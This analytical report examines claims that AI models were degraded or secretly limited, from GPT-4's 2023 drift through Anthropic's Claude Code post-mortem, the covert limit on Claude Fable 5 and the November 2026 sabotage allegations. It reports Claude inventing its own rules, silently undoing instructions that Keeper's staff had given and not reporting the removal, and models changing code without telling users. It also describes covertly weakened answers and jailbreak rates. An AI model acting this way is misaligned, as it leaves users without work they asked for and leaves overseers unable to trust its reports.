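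That shows GPT-4 got worse for anyone who depended on the old prompt, but it isn't evidence that the model lost the skill, because nobody showed that the June version would fail if made to write out the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that these users were worse off, remarking that it is little comfort to hear that a capability still exists but now needs new prompts.

The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI had released separately, so it could not test the rumour that OpenAI was secretly altering a model under an unchanged name. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the study was not alleging deliberate degradation. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

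Two rows of the table bear on safety updates. In June, GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions, and a popular jailbreak worked on 31% of them, down from 78%. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. Over the same three months, GPT-4 began declining most questions from ordinary public opinion polls, such as whether the United States will become less important in the world. The study doesn't show that one change caused both effects, but a user who saw only the refusals to answer poll questions could reasonably have called the model worse.

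A similar argument began in late 2023, when ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and left tasks half finished. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the behaviour was not intentional. In January 2024 it released a new preview model meant to reduce the problem, but it did not publicly establish the cause.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

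In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported answers that were inconsistent or worse than usual. This time the company investigated, and it traced the reports to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's published post-mortem.

The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. It usually affected a small share of traffic, but in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting that corrupted the output of servers using Google's TPU chips. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third was a hidden error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that shortlists the most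 probable next words and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These faults did not change the models' weights, and each affected different models on different hardware at different rates. One user could get broken code while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Anthropic said this mix of symptoms had hidden the causes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of notices on its status page, shows that the company announced on September 12 that it had found the causes. Users had been complaining for weeks by then.

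Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The denial and the 16% figure depend on its private records, but it did publish code that reproduced the compiler fault. On the forum Hacker News, the programmer Mike Hearn complained that this code only printed its results, whereas a proper automated test would fail if the fault returned.

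### The Claude Code dispute of spring 2026

The next dispute concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It is a harness that runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model. Complaints about it spread in March 2026, and on April 2 someone posted a long analysis on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that readers connected the GitHub account to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, who had linked to it on LinkedIn.

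Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 uses of tools such as opening or editing a file, according to VentureBeat. Laurenzo concluded that in February Claude began to reason less, stop early and edit code before studying it. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) gives the two main figures: reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, and the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

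This was much better evidence than an impression, but it had weaknesses. The sessions came from one group of users, with no comparison group doing fixed tasks. The reasoning depth was an estimate, and Claude itself had analysed the logs and written the report. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 in early February, so any earlier sessions would have used a different model.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and Hacker News. He said that a recent change hid the model's reasoning from the screen and saved transcripts without reducing it, and that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also named two changes that did affect how much the model reasoned. Since February 9, Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason about each request. On March 3, Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting to medium.

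Cherny's answer didn't fully explain the decline. Hidden reasoning doesn't account for Claude reading fewer files, because file reads appear in the logs either way. The lower effort setting can't explain a decline that had already happened by late February. Only adaptive thinking began early enough, and another of Cherny's comments suggests that it caused trouble. A user had sent him five sessions in which Claude made things up. Cherny said that all five had run at high effort, and that the responses with invented details contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. One person who tried this reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the five sessions tried it too and soon had more bad sessions.

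On April 12, BridgeMind, the company that runs BridgeBench, posted seemingly stronger evidence. It reported that on BridgeBench's test of how often models invent facts, Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy and second place to 68.3% and tenth place within a week. BridgeMind said this proved the model was "nerfed".

Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that BridgeMind's first score came from six tasks and its second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single invented answer in a test that BridgeMind had not repeated. Calcraft's 87.6% differs from BridgeMind's 83.3% for the same run, so he presumably used a different scoring measure. Opus 4.6 had no earlier score on the 24 new tasks. If the two measures are close enough to combine, it averaged about 64% on them, so the fall from 83.3%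 to 68.3% mostly reflects harder questions.

Cherny called the accusation of secret weakening false and said Anthropic had told users about the new effort setting in the changelog (the public list of updates) and in a message inside Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, another employee, wrote on April 11 that Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve demand better. VentureBeat notes that Shihipar had announced a different response to demand on March 26, under which subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, and about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. That change reduced how much people could use Claude without affecting the quality of its answers. But it confirmed that Anthropic was short of capacity, which made the theory of secret weakening easier to believe.

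### The April 23 post-mortem

On April 23, Anthropic published its findings. It traced the complaints to three changes, all in Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | In effect | Models | What Anthropic intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster answers, slightly less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Delete it once, after a long pause |
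| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter answers of the same quality |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. After users complained, the company made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic later called the decision to lower the setting "the wrong tradeoff".

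The second change was meant to reduce processing. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that the reasons for its previous edits remain available. The service temporarily keeps a processed copy of the conversation, so it has less to process when the next message arrives. Once a user has been away for over an hour, that copy is gone and the service has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by deleting the old reasoning once. Because of a programming error, Claude Code kept deleting it at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Claude continued working, but with less and less record of what it was doing and why. Each deletion also made the saved copy unusable, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out so quickly.

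This fault occurred only after a long pause, but long pauses were common among heavy users. Willison (2026) had 11 open sessions left idle for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

The third change was a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no drop in performance and released it with Opus 4.7. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

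The 3% drop deserves the same scrutiny as BridgeMind's 15 points. Anthropic did not name the test or give its size. If the test had 500 tasks and a typical score of 80%, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 3-point drop could easily be chance. A drop in both models makes chance less likely, but singling out the one test in a wide set that showed a drop makes it more likely again. Withdrawing the instruction was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic has weaker evidence that the instruction did harm than it has for the reasoning fault, because it found the error behind that fault in the code.

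Anthropic's testing had failed in a different way each time. The tests detected that medium effort made the model perform worse, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind. They missed the harm from the shorter answers because the original set of tests was too narrow. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the reasoning fault, partly because few of them involved a session left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the version that customers had. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code, the reviewer found the error using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6.

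Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in introducing changes that might reduce intelligence.

### Testing both sides' claims

Users were right that quality had fallen, but nobody has a reliable figure for how far. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives neither the method nor the number of tasks. It also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures compare two models and barely differ, so we can't use them to judge whether Claude Code got worse in March.

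The post-mortem does not support the more serious accusation that Anthropic secretly suppressed the model's reasoning. A Hacker News user who claimed to have written the AMD report said Anthropic varied the reasoning with server load and hid it so that nobody would notice. But the same comment put the reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth almost around the clock, which would be unexpected if the limit followed demand. None of the three causes identified in the post-mortem depended on load. Two were mistakes, and Anthropic had announced the third to users.

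That announced change was still deliberate, since Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly worse answers when it made it the default. Suppression includes deliberate degradation that a company discloses, so the lower default counts as suppression for users who stayed on it. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only if "models" means the weights. The disclosure also did not reach everyone. One programmer on Hacker News learned of the new default only after losing about a day's work to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that some people using Claude's desktop app could not change the setting.

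Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. Lower effort gave faster answers and made subscribers' allowances last longer, but it also saved computing power that Anthropic badly needed. The company told Axios that the change had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power. Internal records might show which reason mattered most, but outsiders can't tell, because any of them would have led to the same setting.

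The early denials were too confident. When Cherny replied to Laurenzo in early April, the reasoning fault was active and Anthropic had not yet identified it, so his explanation was incomplete even if he believed it. Shihipar's post of April 11 is more awkward because the day before, Anthropic had fixed a fault that made Claude forgetful, yet he said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims then circulating. He may have meant only the claims about demand. Even so, Anthropic did not tell users about the fault until April 23. LeadDev quotes a software executive who noted that the post-mortem came about seven weeks after the first change.

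Some complaints remain unexplained. The post-mortem lists nothing before March 4, so it doesn't account for the decline that Laurenzo's analysis dated to February. It also omits adaptive thinking, which Cherny had singled out as a likely problem two weeks earlier. Anthropic may have ruled that out, but it did not say so. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the post-mortem also leaves out users' concern that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. The explanation for usage allowances running out too quickly may also be incomplete. An Anthropic employee had confirmed an intentional change on March 6 that made some saved conversations expire sooner, and one user blamed it for the same problem.

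Anthropic says none of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16. BridgeMind ran its second test on April 12, and results on the six tasks common to both runs barely changed. This fits Anthropic's account, though six tasks are too few to reveal a small decline.

Public records confirm parts of the post-mortem but raise questions about others. Claude Code's changelog has more than 30 entries for April 16, including changes to keyboard shortcuts, but none mentions the instruction to write less, which Anthropic later blamed for lower quality. VentureBeat reports that the April 7 entry restored high effort for business customers and people paying through the API. That list doesn't include individual subscribers, but Anthropic says it reversed the change that day and mentions no exceptions.

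Because Claude Code runs on the user's computer, a skilled user can inspect much of what it sends. One of the April 16 updates lets users record the full text of each request and response. The recording should show the system prompt, the effort setting and whether earlier reasoning is missing, so an outsider could now catch all three kinds of change. A Reddit user has already claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after April 20. The phrases this user cited differ from the 25-word and 100-word limits that Anthropic withdrew, so the user and Anthropic may both be right. Old sessions are harder to check. The Hacker News user who claimed to have written the AMD report said that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days unless the user changes a setting, so by April most people had nothing from February to compare.

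Anthropic said it had immediately confirmed that the API was unaffected, but nobody outside the company can inspect what happens after a request reaches its servers. In the Hacker News discussion of Laurenzo's report, one programmer who used Claude through a different harness, which had barely changed since December, described the same decline. If Anthropic is right, that programmer had a run of bad luck or had begun to notice old flaws. Repeated tests of the API, starting before February, could have shown whether its performance had declined.

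## Deliberate hidden limits, admitted and alleged

The Claude Code post-mortem revealed no hidden suppression. In June 2026, however, Anthropic released a model designed to give some users worse answers without telling them when it did so. Anthropic described this design in the model's system card.

### Claude Fable 5's first two days

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, most of its new safeguards were visible fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8, but page 13 of the 319-page system card described a hidden limit on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. According to the original passage, reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you,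 you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

Anthropic gave three examples of its methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. A steering vector is a set of numbers the service adds to the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a service can attach to the main model when needed. With any of these methods, the answer still comes from Fable 5, so the model name returned with it would be accurate and the user couldn't detect the change from it.

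Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could have been large. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and all the affected requests came from them, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, the share would have been 3%. Customers couldn't check the forecast because they couldn't see which answers the limits had changed.

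The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Some of the critics usually side with Anthropic on safety. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic had described a narrower target, but outsiders could not tell where the limit stopped.

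Anthropic backed down late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that, starting that week, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see a notice every time, while programmers using the API would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card to match on June 11.

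Anthropic had told the public that the original limit existed, but it did not tell users when the limit applied to them. Somebody who had read page 13 would know that a poor answer about training infrastructure might be deliberate, but could not tell whether a particular answer was. The disclosure is good evidence about Anthropic's honesty as a company, but it was almost no help to a user trying to work out why some code ran badly.

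### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic explained its choice in a post that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces. Set out in steps, with the assumptions filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Some help with building frontier models is risky enough to withhold.
2. A visible limit shows people which requests it catches, so they can reword a blocked request until it gets through.
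3. A visible limit therefore has to catch the rewordings too, which means drawing it wider and spending longer on testing.
4. A wider limit blocks more harmless work.
5. A hidden limit gives no such signal, so it can stay narrow.

If all five are true, hiding the limit spares many harmless users a block they would otherwise have met.

Anthropic's support for the first step is tentative. It worries about speeding up rival developers whose systems could be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards, though it writes that it remains "uncertain about the severity of these risks". A person can accept this worry and still think the right response is to refuse openly.

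The second and third steps are sound, and a simple calculation shows how much probing can matter. Suppose a narrow classifier catches 80% of the requests it is meant to catch, and each rewording is an independent attempt. A person who can see each result and tries five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting through at least once. To reduce that to 10%, the classifier would have to catch about 98% of attempts. Real rewordings aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but anyone who can see each result has an advantage.

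There is also evidence for the fourth step. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which refused almost half of ordinary traffic, is an extreme example. After the reversal in June 2026, Anthropic warned Fable 5's users to expect more false positives. It acknowledged in the revised system card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision later. Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on June 10 and was downgraded to the weaker model, though the same question worked normally soon afterwards. The biology classifier, which had been visible from the start, presumably caused the downgrade, but the case still shows that a hurried visible limit can catch harmless work.

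However, this drawback seems to shrink with time. The later system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, close to the 0.03% that Anthropic expected its hidden limits to affect. The comparison is imperfect, since AI development may be harder to separate from ordinary programming than weapons research is, but it suggests that the argument for hiding a limit applies mainly when a company is in a hurry. This fits Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take time to get right and that invisible ones had allowed it to "ship quickly".

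The fifth step is the weakest, because people who build frontier models measure their results. They can time a piece of code, watch how fast a training run improves, or give the same task to a competitor's model. A large lab that did this routinely would have a fair chance of noticing that Fable 5's help was poor in one area, even if it couldn't prove why. The hidden limit might therefore have worked less well against the well-funded rivals it was meant for than against a graduate student with one project and no budget for comparisons, who probably wouldn't notice it.

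### The objections

A user who gets a refusal can take the question elsewhere, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it for days. In its argument, Anthropic compares how many harmless requests each kind of limit catches, but not how much time each mistake wastes. Suppose a visible limit wrongly catches 300 harmless requests and each user loses five minutes finding another model, for a total of 25 hours. If a hidden limit wrongly catches only ten requests, but each user loses an eight-hour day to bad code, the total is 80 hours. Nobody has measured these losses, and with other figures the hidden limit could waste less time, but a low false-positive rate alone doesn't show that it would.

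A hidden limit can also distort published research. If a student asks Fable 5 to write code for two ways of training a small language model, and the limit weakens only one of the programs, the student could conclude that the other method is better and publish the result. Reviewers would see an ordinary experiment. Understanding AI reports that critics also worry the restrictions would stop academics from benchmarking the model itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert concluded that he could not trust the model in his own field, and called an AI that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned".

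The hidden limit also drew a commercial objection, since it enforced Anthropic's existing ban on using Claude to develop competing models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would increase its own power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for the other risky areas, and saw "market entrenchment tactics" in the difference. The system card gives some support to both a safety motive and a commercial one. In its introduction, Anthropic justifies the limit by the risks of faster AI development, but the title of a later section refers to the original version as "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic may well have had both motives, which is Breunig's view in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026),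 and no public evidence separates them.

The longest-lasting damage is to Anthropic's credibility. A denial barely lowers a suspicion of suppression, as the worked example near the start showed. If the events of June raise someone's initial suspicion from 10% to 30%, again only as an illustration, the same denial lowers it to about 29%. On June 11, Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

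The episode also provides some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company published the limit on the day of release, when outsiders would have found it very hard to prove that the limit existed. A reasonable reading is that Anthropic was willing to weaken answers covertly but felt obliged to disclose that it was doing so. If so, a system card that mentions no hidden limits is slightly reassuring, though readers still have only the company's word for it.

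### OpenAI's rerouted requests and reported effort cut

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint four months earlier. On February 5, 2026, it said in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* that classifiers would monitor use of its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, for suspicious security work. It warned that developers doing legitimate security work "may be impacted" while it adjusted the system.

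A week later, a subscriber using GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become much slower and felt different from that morning. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the answers came from a GPT-5.2 snapshot dated December 2025. The log appears in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News discussion. The subscriber later commented there that the rerouting had returned despite an identity check that should have prevented it.

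OpenAI did not deny the practice. In the developer-forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes its explanation that people could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to add notices to all versions of Codex, its coding tool, "to make users aware that they are being rerouted", so it was already rerouting people before those notices were in place everywhere. A bug had also caused the system to flag some users by mistake. The forum user suspected that OpenAI was using false alarms to take the model back from its customers, but offered no evidence of that intention.

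The table compares what happened to a flagged request under each arrangement.

| Product | What the user received | Notice | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch (AI development only) | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | None, by design | None that Anthropic described |
| Fable 5 after the reversal, in apps | An answer from Opus 4.8 | Every time | The substitute's name |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex tool | An answer from GPT-5.2 | Planned, but not yet everywhere | The substitute's name, in detailed logs |
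| GPT-5.3-Codex through the API | No answer | An error message | An error code for cybersecurity policy |

OpenAI's rerouting was also suppression by the standard applied to Anthropic, except where the bug caused it. OpenAI meant some users to get a weaker model, and those who got no notice had to discover this for themselves. But OpenAI said it intended to tell them, whereas Anthropic designed its limit so that users would not notice. OpenAI's method was also much easier to expose, because one suspicious subscriber could document the substitution from a log. A log from Fable 5 at launch would have shown the right model name beside the weakened answer.

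The evidence for a second OpenAI case is much weaker. In July 2026, the company reportedly lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol without notice, but this is unconfirmed, whereas OpenAI acknowledged the Codex rerouting. Sol is the most capable of the three models introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9. Because a single score would hide how much reasoning the model had used, an earlier version of the card gave test results as a curve across effort levels, and a cut in effort would move users to a lower point on that curve.

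The cut is said to have affected Sol's max setting, which OpenAI was using in its advertising. On July 29, OpenAI claimed in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that Sol "with max reasoning" beat Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding ability at less than half the cost. If OpenAI reduced max after that test, its customers were getting less than advertised, but if it did so earlier, the published score already reflects the reduction. Saved records of how much the model reasoned about the same prompts on different dates would show whether a cut took place.

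OpenAI's cuts to GPT-5.2's reasoning in January make the claim plausible. But those cuts had no stated connection to safety, and even a confirmed cut to Sol would not by itself show that OpenAI weakened the model to make it safer.

### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

Hidden limits became a public issue again on November 24, when the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of AI research. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model answers users. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that Arbus also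 mentioned a limit trained into the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic had disclosed that limit when it released the model earlier in the month. In the announcement, which Breunig quotes, Anthropic said it had held back the research skills most likely to speed up AI development, including designing better language-model architectures and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that it had left ordinary programming and most machine learning research unaffected.

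Arbus's denial holds only if "degrade" excludes visible fallbacks. The same announcement describes a visible fallback to Claude Opus 5 for a few topics in AI development, including kernels for certain unusual chips. That is a downgrade at serving time, although an open one.

So a researcher who found Fable 5.2 disappointing at kernel work could have been right, for a reason Anthropic had already published. Breunig notes that the model scores below GLM-5.3, a rival, on a benchmark of AI development. That result is consistent with the disclosed limit, and no secret limit is needed to explain it. Schirano and others made a more serious accusation, that Claude actively damages people's projects.

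One piece of evidence came from a developer who posts as Astropulse, who on November 27 compared two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and had built the other with Google's Gemini Neon and trained it for only 4,000. He also had Gemini Neon audit his other projects, and said that removing Claude's changes made one stage of the software 1.6 times faster. This is a weak test of sabotage because it compares only one attempt with each tool, and the second attempt may have benefited from what he learned in the first. Inefficient code is also common enough that a determined reviewer could find some in most projects, whoever wrote them.

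The most specific allegation came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the dating company Keeper, who was using Claude to build its matchmaking software. The software considered users' skin-tone preferences and estimated IQs. On November 27, Kozloski wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore the skin-tone preferences and had deliberately spoiled the IQ model.

*Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) details Kozloski's evidence. An audit by Gemini 4 Neon found rules in Keeper's live code that treated skin tone as a protected field. Kozloski shared a test in which a member marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important", and the software discarded the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper calculated that about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks had lost them this way. The company was still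 gathering evidence about the IQ model.

Kozloski also posted a timestamped record of Claude's work. As Pearl describes it, Claude seemed to agree to add the policy on race that Keeper's staff had requested, then removed it without reporting the removal. If the record is accurate and complete, this was more than an ordinary bug, because Claude overrode an instruction and the people who had given it found out only from an audit.

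Arbus responded to the wider complaints later on November 27. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work", he wrote, though he accepted that it makes mistakes. He thought some of the reports reflected "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and said Anthropic was trying to reduce the problem in future models. He also called June's hidden limits a mistake, and pointed out that some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 system card.

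Anthropic's side published little that anyone could check. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, noted on November 28 that the denial was an employee's post on X, written on the company's behalf, and that the company had issued no official statement. Pearl asked Anthropic for comment and received no reply. Arbus's explanation matches Kozloski's record fairly well, since a rule Claude had invented for itself could make it undo an instruction it had earlier accepted. It also fits the lost eye-colour preference, since a crude rule that rejected any entry mentioning skin tone would have that side effect, while a saboteur would gain nothing from it. But a plain programming error could do the same, and Arbus did not say he had examined Keeper's case.

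Breunig offers the more general explanation that developers now train models to make decisions without constantly asking permission. In his experiments, Claude would respond to a passing remark by changing several variables at once without telling him, and he then had to find the changes and repeat the run. He had seen similar behaviour from GPT and GLM models, and from models whose guardrails had been removed. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely stopped it. A secret safeguard would be unlikely to cause the same fault in models from several companies, or to be so easy to override with instructions.

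Claude's explanations don't support either side's case. Schirano complained that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but never say why. Breunig points out that models will usually apologise to an angry user even when they were right. Claude is therefore about as likely to admit a mistake whether or not anything was wrong.

Kozloski's evidence makes it likely that Keeper's software discarded preferences it should have kept. It does not show that Anthropic intended this, though the effect on Keeper's members was the same either way. The limits that Anthropic has admitted concern AI development, and a dating app is far outside that field, so June's events show that the company was capable of hiding a limit but are weak evidence that it did so here. In this report's terms, the lost preferences are degradation, and nobody has shown that they are suppression.

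As of November 27, Breunig had not seen anyone publish a full session record or a repeatable experiment. Keeper could release the complete session, including its original instructions and every change to the code, so outsiders could see when the rule appeared and what prompted it. They could then give the same task to Claude several times, and to other models, with and without the request about skin tone. The audits need a similar control, because both Kozloski and Astropulse relied on a Google model to judge a competitor's work. A fairer audit would mix code from several models, hide which model wrote each piece, and count how often the auditor reports sabotage in each model's code.

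## Testing a model before and after an update

Outside testers had an unusually clear chance to compare a product before and after a safety update when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 and returned with stricter safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had warned would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company announced no change to the model's weights.

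The first public results differed. BridgeMind, whose April accusation against Opus 4.6 had relied on comparing two different sets of tasks, reported that Fable 5's debugging score on BridgeBench had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each, Fable 5's results were mostly unchanged. Both findings can be accurate because the tests use different tasks and treat blocked requests differently.

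### A debugging score of 25.9

BridgeMind's debugging test included 12 tasks in the programming language TypeScript. The classifier blocked Fable 5 on nine of them, and Opus 4.8 took over. BridgeMind scored all nine as zero, which reasonably measures how often Fable 5 finishes a task itself. But someone using one of Claude's apps would have received Opus 4.8's nine answers, some of which might have been right.

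The nine zeros explain most of the fall, but even perfect answers on the other three of the twelve tasks would give a score of only 25.0, below the published 25.9. The debugging score may include other tasks or give some tasks more weight, or the blocked tasks may have earned a little credit. A file of results for each task would explain this small discrepancy.

A simple formula separates the parts of any such score:

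*S* = (1 − *f*) × *A* + *f* × *B*

Here *S* is the published score and *f* is the share of tasks diverted to the fallback. *A* is the main model's accuracy on the tasks it finishes itself. *B* is the fallback's accuracy on the diverted tasks, or zero if the tester counts every diversion as a failure.

Suppose Fable 5 kept its June accuracy of 86.2% on a quarter of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 solved 60% of the rest (the 60% is invented). The score would be about 67% if Opus 4.8's answers were counted and about 22% if they were replaced with zeros. The same set of answers could therefore be reported as a moderate decline or a collapse.

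The right score for a blocked request depends on how a person reaches the model. A programmer who uses the API without turning on the fallback gets no answer, so zero is correct. In Claude Code, a blocked request automatically switches the subscriber to Opus 4.8, so the higher score is closer to the truth.

Arena's flat votes are also easy to explain, because visitors bring their own questions and probably few of these resemble an attempt to find a software flaw. If the classifier sent 5% of questions to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 won 55% of those votes where Fable 5 would have won 60%, Fable 5's win rate would drop by a quarter of a point. The votes are evidence against a broad decline, but they would barely change even if debugging had become far worse.

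A larger test showed a loss in the same area as BridgeMind's. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares June and July results on two of the company's benchmarks of professional work. Fable 5 fell from 65.5% to 54.8% on APEX-SWE, which covers software engineering. Half of that score comes from integration (building and connecting systems), where the model lost only two points. The other half comes from observability (diagnosing faults from the records that software produces as it runs), where the model fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. This drop accounts for nine-tenths of the overall loss.

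Chance is unlikely to explain the 10.7-point fall from June to July. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a margin of error of 6.2 points for the June score. If that is a 95% margin and July's was similar, two independent runs of an unchanged product would rarely differ by more than about 9 points.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often the classifier intervened. In June, Opus 4.8 scored about 44% on observability. If the diverted tasks were typical and Opus 4.8 solved its usual share of them, the classifier would have to divert about 74% of tasks to lower the score that far. If Mercor counted blocked tasks as failures, blocking 28% would be enough. Mercor noted that blocked prompts go to Opus 4.8 but didn't say how many were blocked, so readers can't tell which figure is closer. The 74% estimate is too high if Opus 4.8 does worse when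 it takes over partway through a task, as it may have done on Terminal-Bench.

Mercor's second benchmark, APEX-Agents, works as a control. It contains tasks from law, banking and consulting, and Fable 5 scored 43.6% before the update and 43.3% after. This pattern is expected from a classifier aimed at cybersecurity, but not from a general weakening of the model. Anthropic had knowingly accepted the extra false positives and announced them, so the loss in debugging was disclosed suppression.

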